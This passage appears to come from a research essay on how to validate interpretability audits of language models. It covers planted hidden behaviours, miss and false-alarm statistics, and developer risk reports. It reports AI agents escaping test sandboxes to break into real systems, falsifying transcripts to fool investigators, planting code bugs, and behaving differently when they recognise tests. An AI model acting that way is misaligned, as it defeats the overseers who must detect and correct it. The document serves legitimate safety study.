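With a typical model organism, the reference is the model from just before the fine-tuning, so the difference is almost entirely what the researchers trained in. A developer auditing its own model also has earlier versions, but it doesn't know when a flaw appeared. If the developer saved the reference after the model learned the flaw, both versions have it and it largely cancels out. If the reference is much older, the difference includes everything else the model has learned since.

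Szablewski and colleagues used an ancestor from before the preference training as their reference, so the differences they measured also include some effects of ordinary training. They also tried a sibling that had been through similar preference training without the planted behaviour. Switching to the sibling changed the logit lens results considerably, while activation oracles and steering often gave similar results with either reference. A sibling is the closest thing to a control group, but a developer that hasn't yet identified a flaw can't train a sibling without it.

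Access to a reference can also change which training methods look easy to audit. Activation oracles' accuracy on the Italian-food models varied widely between training methods when the oracles read differences from the reference, but was roughly constant when they read the models alone.

### Damaged model organisms

Training in a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model, and an auditor may get different results on a damaged model than on a normal one. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace propose three checks:

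- The model should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
- It should keep the abilities of the model it started from, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which rates replies in conversation.
- Its outputs and activations should look natural. They convert a judge's accuracy *d* at telling its reasoning from the original model's into the score 2(1 − *d*), so guessing gives 1 and perfect recognition gives 0. They also check whether activation differences of the kind Minder and colleagues studied reveal the behaviour.

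They applied these checks to 80 of Pando's car-buying models. The models kept 85.7% of the original's conversation score but only 46.7% of its score for natural reasoning. They also tested three Pando models that had ordinary web text mixed into their training data. These did worse, with conversation scores 37% to 38% lower than the original's, and the judge recognised their reasoning at least 96% of the time.

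Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) describes a more direct giveaway. Some AuditBench models based on Qwen had learned from the documents about PRISM-4, the fictional assistant. Of 18,584 replies to prompts that didn't mention PRISM-4, 15.2% brought up the assistant or its fictional developer. Arcadia Alignment examined 300 of those replies and found that 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of that 41% described the hidden behaviour as established fact. That is roughly 3% of all replies, so an auditor who read a hundred would probably find a description of the hidden behaviour.

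A team of independent researchers said they had turned this kind of leak into an auditing tool. The tool collects many completions from a model and ranks them by how much less likely a trusted reference model would be to write them. The team reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, the highest of any tool they knew of, but warned that a deceptive future model would not leak its training data in this way.

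Arcadia Alignment also found that one of the Qwen models often failed to use its reasoning format properly. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, and that the benchmark's main results came from Llama models. That probably explains the broken reasoning, but not the leaked documents. Another commenter thought most of the other evidence of damage was weak, because the fall in general knowledge was small and a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

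### Retraining Pando's models

Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the 80 Pando models with DPO, giving each new model the same decision rule as the old one and requiring at least 95% accuracy on new cases. The new models were closer to the original Gemma. For rules with up to four fields, the conversation score rose from 80% to 92% of Gemma's, and the judge's accuracy at recognising the reasoning fell from 76% to 58%.

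They then ran nine tools on the old and new models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation scores had improved most. Together, changes in the four validation scores explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond what the rule's size explained. No other tool showed a link that passed all their checks.

In one model, the rule depended mainly on the car's brand. Before retraining, the logit lens readings led the auditor to a rule based on price alone in four out of five attempts. After retraining, the auditor found a rule based on both brand and price in four out of five attempts. In the six cases where the model rejected a BMW, brand names appeared among the top ten tokens 13 times before retraining and 64 times after.

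Simply comparing the old models with one another would have been misleading. Those with better general abilities were easier to audit with nearly every tool, but the same was true for an auditor who saw ten of the model's decisions and nothing else, so the model's abilities could not have been helping. The pattern arose because some rules are simpler than they look. A decision tree may mention three fields but give the same answer on both branches of most questions, so only one field matters. Such a rule is easy to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage to the model's general abilities. Once Wang, Bau and Wallace accounted for this, the correlations largely disappeared. Comparing each rule before and after retraining avoids the problem, much as difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between groups.

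### Are models closer to the original easier to read?

Wang, Bau and Wallace also reanalysed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models and found a correlation of +0.76 between a model's general knowledge and how well the logit lens worked on it. The two studies appear to disagree, because one found that realistic training often hides the behaviour and the other found that models that stay closer to the original are easier to interpret.

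Much of the conflict disappears when the results are separated by method. The +0.76 correlation applies only to the logit lens without a reference model. With a reference model, the logit lens correlation was +0.16. For activation oracles, the correlation was −0.08 with a reference model and −0.31 without one. None of these last three correlations is distinguishable from zero. Szablewski and colleagues' evidence that integrated training hides behaviours comes mostly from activation oracles and steering, used with a reference model.

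Their data on submarines contain both patterns. When the logit lens is applied to differences, the model trained on demonstrations alone scores highest and the integrated model lowest. When it is applied to the models alone, at the highest-scoring layer, the order is nearly reversed. The integrated model scores 0.08%, the other two preference-trained models about 0.05%, and the two trained on demonstrations 0.02%.

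The correlation of +0.76 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that it mostly reflects a contrast between nine models trained with DPO and ten trained on demonstrations or documents, so any other difference between these kinds of training could produce it. The submarine scores behind it are below 0.1% and come from a middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found that no model rose above the noise floor without a reference. The tokens that the judge counted as relevant to submarines included "rail" and "defenders", and preference training may make such words more prominent in any model. Applying the submarine judge to cake models trained in the same ways would test this, because any correlation that remained could not be due to submarines.

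The Pando result is stronger because it compares models with identical rules, but those models also differ in training method, with DPO used for some and another kind of training for others. Results from a third set of models suggest that the effect of staying close to the original model varies. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained medical biases into Llama 3.1 8B and kept 163 models that showed their bias reliably. Among models that recommended low doses for Asian patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of +0.49). Among models biased by the patient's gender or age, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation (−0.40 and −0.49).

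A better test would change how close a model is to the original without changing how it was trained. Wang, Bau and Wallace use a technique that could do this, which is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>trained</sub>.

In one model that recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers almost unchanged, at 72% to 76%. Over the full range tested, medical accuracy and natural reasoning moved back towards the original model's as *q* fell. Researchers could run each white-box method at several values of *q* within the range where the behaviour rate stays constant, with and without a reference model. If the scores rose as *q* fell, closeness to the original model would be making the behaviour easier to read. If they stayed the same, the training method would be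 the more likely cause.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A more direct test would use flaws that arose in ordinary training and that researchers later confirmed by other means, such as tracing them to faulty data. An auditor who hadn't heard of the flaw would examine the model, and researchers would check the auditor's findings against the training records.

Some of AuditBench's models provide material for a small test of this kind by accident, because faulty data taught them to write the user's next message. Running white-box tools on these models and on the retrained versions would show which tools detect the fault, and how often they report it in models that don't have it.

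Wang, Bau and Wallace confirmed an unplanned change in some of their medical models by examining the models' writing rather than their activations. After they mixed general conversations into the training data, a judge could more easily recognise the models' reasoning. With one set of conversations, 11% of the reasoning on maths problems contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Bulleted lists were common in those conversations, and models trained only on them also became easier to recognise.

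Natural flaws also have a selection problem, because researchers can only confirm the ones that some other method found. Suppose a model family has 100 flaws and behavioural tests reveal 90 of them. An interpretability method might find 80 of those 90, but only 1 of the 10 that behavioural tests miss. Its measured detection rate would be 89%, but its rate would be only 10% on the flaws where a safety case would most depend on it. Researchers would get a less biased estimate by using flaws they discover from training records before anyone sees them in the model's behaviour.

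Planted behaviours could avoid this problem if they were hard enough to find. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models meant to resemble a real case from worst-case models, which need not be realistic but should be at least as difficult as a real case. A method that succeeded on a true worst case would also succeed on easier natural flaws. The integrated and distilled models are closer to a worst case, but they are small, their behaviours are harmless, and there may be much harder cases. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, because they become more entangled with everything else the model learns.

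## What must a validation show before a safety case can rely on it?

A developer that examines a model, finds no hidden objective and concludes that the model has none has made several assumptions along the way. A search catches a flaw only if the flaw is active on some of the inputs the auditors examine, the tool then shows a sign of it, and the auditors recognise that sign. The detection rate *d* is therefore a product:

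*d* = P(active on the inputs examined) × P(tool shows it, if active) × P(auditors recognise it, if shown).

With invented figures of 80%, 90% and 90%, *d* is 65%, so this search would miss about a third of all flaws even though no single step looks weak.

The table follows the reasoning from "we found nothing" to "there is nothing".

| What the developer knows | What it concludes | What it has to assume |
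| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditors reported no flaw | The tool's output contained no sign of one | Competent use: the auditors would have recognised a sign |
| The output contained no sign | The model has no flaw of the kind tested | Sensitivity: the tool rarely misses such flaws |
| The tool rarely missed flaws in test models | It would rarely miss them in this model | Transfer: the test models resemble this one in the ways that matter |
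| The auditors dismissed the warnings they did get | Those warnings were false | False-alarm rate: healthy models produce similar warnings |

Researchers often score a tool without its user, so it is easy to overlook whether the user can use it well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their auditing agent often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

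The false-alarm rate matters even when an audit reports no flaws, because real audits nearly always turn up something odd. In early 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was sometimes overeager and pursued strongly worded instructions too aggressively, and judged that a simple drive to complete tasks explained this well. That explanation may be right, but a report of no flaws then means only that the auditors thought they could explain everything they found. A validation therefore has to measure how often auditors explain away a real flaw.

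### What developers report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes several person-weeks of work by interpretability researchers on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this work would have caught misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not expect the work to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers had not studied. Both judgements are reasonable, but Anthropic did not give a numerical probability for "likely".

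Anthropic tests its audits on model organisms. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

| Test models | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective | Human investigators found it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to show ten different quirks | An automated audit found seven |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, made subtly misaligned by nearly realistic training | The automated audit rated all four below their baselines, and a brief manual review found serious deception in each |
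| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic | A person working with an auditing agent found all three and cleared two harmless models |
| A model that puts bugs in code, but only after several sessions with the same memory file | The audit missed it |

These exercises mostly test whole audits, which rely heavily on observing the model's behavior, so they provide little evidence about the interpretability tools alone. Anthropic worked hard to hide the flaw only in the first exercise. The brief review of the Sonnet 4 models also found milder problems in all four baselines. Anthropic attributes these problems to how it trained the baselines, so the review doesn't give a clean false-alarm rate.

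The audit missed the model with the memory file because the model's flaw was never active during the audit. Even a very sensitive tool for reading activations can't help much in that case. Anthropic's routine monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and its checks on training data flagged the data that had produced it. The company considered the miss consistent with its general claim that audits may not detect rare behaviour. It had published a similar limit in February, so it didn't invent this explanation to excuse the miss, but the limit does narrow the claim that the audits can support.

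Anthropic also uses interpretability to make its behavioural tests more believable. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, so researchers suppress the internal representations linked to that recognition and run the tests again. In Mythos Preview, suppressing them modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. This result is reassuring only if the suppression works, and Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real.

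Later in the year, Anthropic's audits before release missed a flaw that nobody had planted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". All four incidents occurred in tests built by one partner, so they are hardly independent misses. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, which should help prevent a repeat but can't show how often its audits would miss a different flaw.

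Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as bad. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it raised its rating of misalignment risk because such disclosures had made it less certain.

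Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* arranges its argument as numbered claims, one of which is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. The alignment assessment supports only one of that claim's four parts. The others rest on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and how Anthropic trained the models in question. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

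METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's report, so they could assess the argument but could not try the tools on models of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR expects later reviews to have different terms.

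More recently, Anthropic has turned interpretability readings into scores. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to something it did. The judge gave 43% of the transcripts a 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

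The 43% also depends on how often the scoring is wrong. If it detects real cases at rate *d* and raises false alarms at rate *f*, then

true share = (0.43 − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If *d* is 80%, the true share is 47% when *f* is 10% but only 18% when *f* is 35%. Comparing the models also requires the error rates to be the same for each.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that should be useful within 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

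Some investigations make no use of a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, the blogger James Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report on the incident and found no mention of interpretability in either. METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, and the investigators could not rule out better forgeries that they had missed.

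### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a developer's auditors have examined 14 model organisms, each with a different hidden behaviour, and found all 14. If the miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the probability of a perfect record on *n* cases is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

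| Independent cases, no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A perfect record on 14 cases is therefore compatible with missing nearly one flaw in five.

AuditBench has 56 models, which might seem to justify the 5% bound, but they share 14 behaviours, with four models for each. An auditor who catches one model flattering its users will probably catch the other three, so the extra successes partly repeat the first. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of cases at

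56 / (1 + 3ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results on models with the same behaviour. If ρ is 1, the 56 models are worth 14 cases. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 22, and the bound is about 13%. On AuditBench the training method made a large difference, so ρ is probably below 1, but nobody has grounds for assuming that it is 0. The perfect record is hypothetical too, since no tool on AuditBench came close to one.

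Anthropic's own exercises succeeded on 15 of 19 models, counting each model once. The auditors, tools and difficulty all changed from one exercise to the next, so these were not independent trials of a single procedure. Even if they had been, the upper bound on the procedure's miss rate would be about 42%.

By Bayes' rule, the miss rate determines how much a clean result should lower the probability a reviewer assigns to the model having the flaw. The table assumes a 10% prior probability of the flaw and a 10% false-alarm rate.

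| Miss rate *m* | Probability of the flaw after a clean result |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 19% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 8.0% |

The 19% bound applies only to flaws like the 14 that the developer tested. If natural flaws are harder to find and the auditors miss 70% of them, the clean result lowers the probability only from 10% to 8%. Testing more model organisms of the same kind could not reveal this problem, because the test records would look the same whether or not natural flaws are harder to find.

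Harmless test models are just as necessary. The saboteur audit at Anthropic cleared both of its harmless models, but with only two cases, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 78%. At that rate, only 22% of harmless models would get a clean result, so a clean result would be weak evidence that a model is harmless. With a 19% miss rate, a model with a clean result would still have nearly a 9% chance of having the flaw.

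This kind of evidence alone cannot support very low probabilities. Reducing a 10% prior to 0.1%, with the false-alarm rate still at 10%, requires a miss rate of about 0.8%. Establishing that rate would take roughly 370 independent cases without a miss.

### How much weight can a clean result bear?

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that researchers can use it to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that failing to do so "tells us little". Henry (2026) quotes this in *Whatever the Odds* and agrees that reading a model's internals is better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. The asymmetry makes sense because an alarm gives auditors something to follow up and a clean result does not. With the 10% prior, a 10% false-alarm rate and a 19% miss rate, an alarm raises the probability of a flaw to 47%, and the auditors can then intervene on the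 suspicious feature, search the training data and try to reproduce the behaviour.

How much a clean result tells us depends on the miss rate. If auditors miss 70% of natural flaws, Nanda is right that it tells us little, but if they miss 19%, it removes about three-quarters of the risk. Anthropic's view that its investigation would probably have caught a broadly active misaligned goal implies a miss rate below 50% for that kind of flaw. The two positions may be compatible, since Nanda is talking about interpretability in general and Anthropic about the flaws that should be easiest to find. But nobody has measured the miss rate on natural flaws, including the ones that should be easiest to find.

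Anthropic's main response is to look for agreement among several kinds of evidence rather than rely on interpretability alone. Suppose an interpretability search and a behavioural audit each miss 19% of flaws and raise false alarms on 10% of healthy models. If their errors are independent, both miss only 3.6% of flaws, and two clean results lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 0.5%. If they miss the same flaws, the second method adds almost nothing. A flaw that appears only in rare situations would escape both, because they use much the same inputs. In the exercise with the memory file, monitoring succeeded where the audit had failed, because it covered the conditions that triggered the behaviour. A second source of inputs is therefore likely to add more than a second tool applied to the same transcripts.

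Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if developers could look inside their models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has. He adds that the opacity of AI systems keeps them out of many safety-critical settings, because developers can't fully set limits on their behaviour. These are reasons to develop better methods rather than to trust current ones when they find no problems.

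The need for interpretability methods is growing because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face incident are further evidence of this. But Henry quotes Google DeepMind's team as writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complex environments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring likewise describes many techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

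For now, an interpretability result that finds no flaws can reasonably support a safety case that would be adequate without it. Such a result can't be the sole basis for a safety case until someone measures how often the method misses flaws similar to those the case must rule out.

### A validation protocol

The failures of econometric and interpretability methods suggest a procedure for measuring that rate:

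1. Fix the claim and the pass mark before testing, because a developer who has seen the results can reclassify a miss as a flaw the method was never meant to find.
2. Don't tell the auditors which models have a flaw or what it is, since people who know the answer can find signs of it in almost any output.
3. Include null networks, along with capable models that have no planted flaw, because without them nobody can estimate the false-alarm rate.
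4. Give another team the same time and computing budget but no access to the internals, so that the tool gets no credit for what questioning would have revealed.
5. Train each behaviour in by several recipes, because a method may detect the traces of one recipe rather than the behaviour.
6. Keep some behaviours and recipes away from everyone who develops the tools, since methods tuned on familiar cases often fail on new ones.
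7. Publish the failures, including those of abandoned versions, because the best of many worthless methods can pass by luck.

The claim needs to be specific enough to be proven wrong. For example, a developer might claim that if its model pursued a hidden objective in at least one in a hundred coding sessions, two auditors with the developer's tools and 40 hours would report it at least 90% of the time. To support this with 95% confidence, the auditors would need to find all of 29 independent flaws, or miss at most one of 46 or two of 61. The developer has to choose one of these tests in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding cases until the record looked good enough. Lee and colleagues ask for interpretability claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This claim is falsifiable, and a second team could check whether the result is reproducible, but only later experience with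 the deployed model can test its prediction.

The claim being validated should also cover what the developer plans to do about an alarm. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had to spot medical emergencies in 400 patient messages. The model flagged only 65 of 144 emergencies, although a probe on its activations distinguished emergencies from harmless messages almost perfectly (0.98 in area under the ROC curve). They then tried to correct the 79 misses by steering the model with the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with emergencies. Neither these features nor random ones corrected any of the misses. A validated probe would therefore support the claim that a developer can detect the problem, but not the claim that steering can fix it.

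Basu and colleagues report their estimate of zero with a 95% confidence interval that extends to 4.6%, and safety cases should include such intervals too. Natural cases can be scarce. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 emergencies in their data, and only 12 came from real patients. Even if a method detected all 12, the upper bound on its miss rate for real messages would be 22%.

Developers can describe what their auditors missed without publishing the test models. An outside body can keep the remaining cases and the answers, as MIB does with its private test set. Lan and colleagues propose recording which claims depend on which experiments, so that when an experiment turns out to be wrong, reviewers can find the claims that relied on it. They also warn against treating guidelines as a definitive checklist, because passing one can create a false sense of rigour. The same warning applies to these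 seven steps, since a developer could follow all of them with model organisms that are far too easy.

Training a model against a detector can make earlier validation of that detector unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection without losing the flaw. Validation can also become outdated as models improve, because newer models may be better at hiding their goals than those the developer used to test its tools. In February, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully repeated its exercises with its newest auditing tools or with model organisms based on its most capable models.
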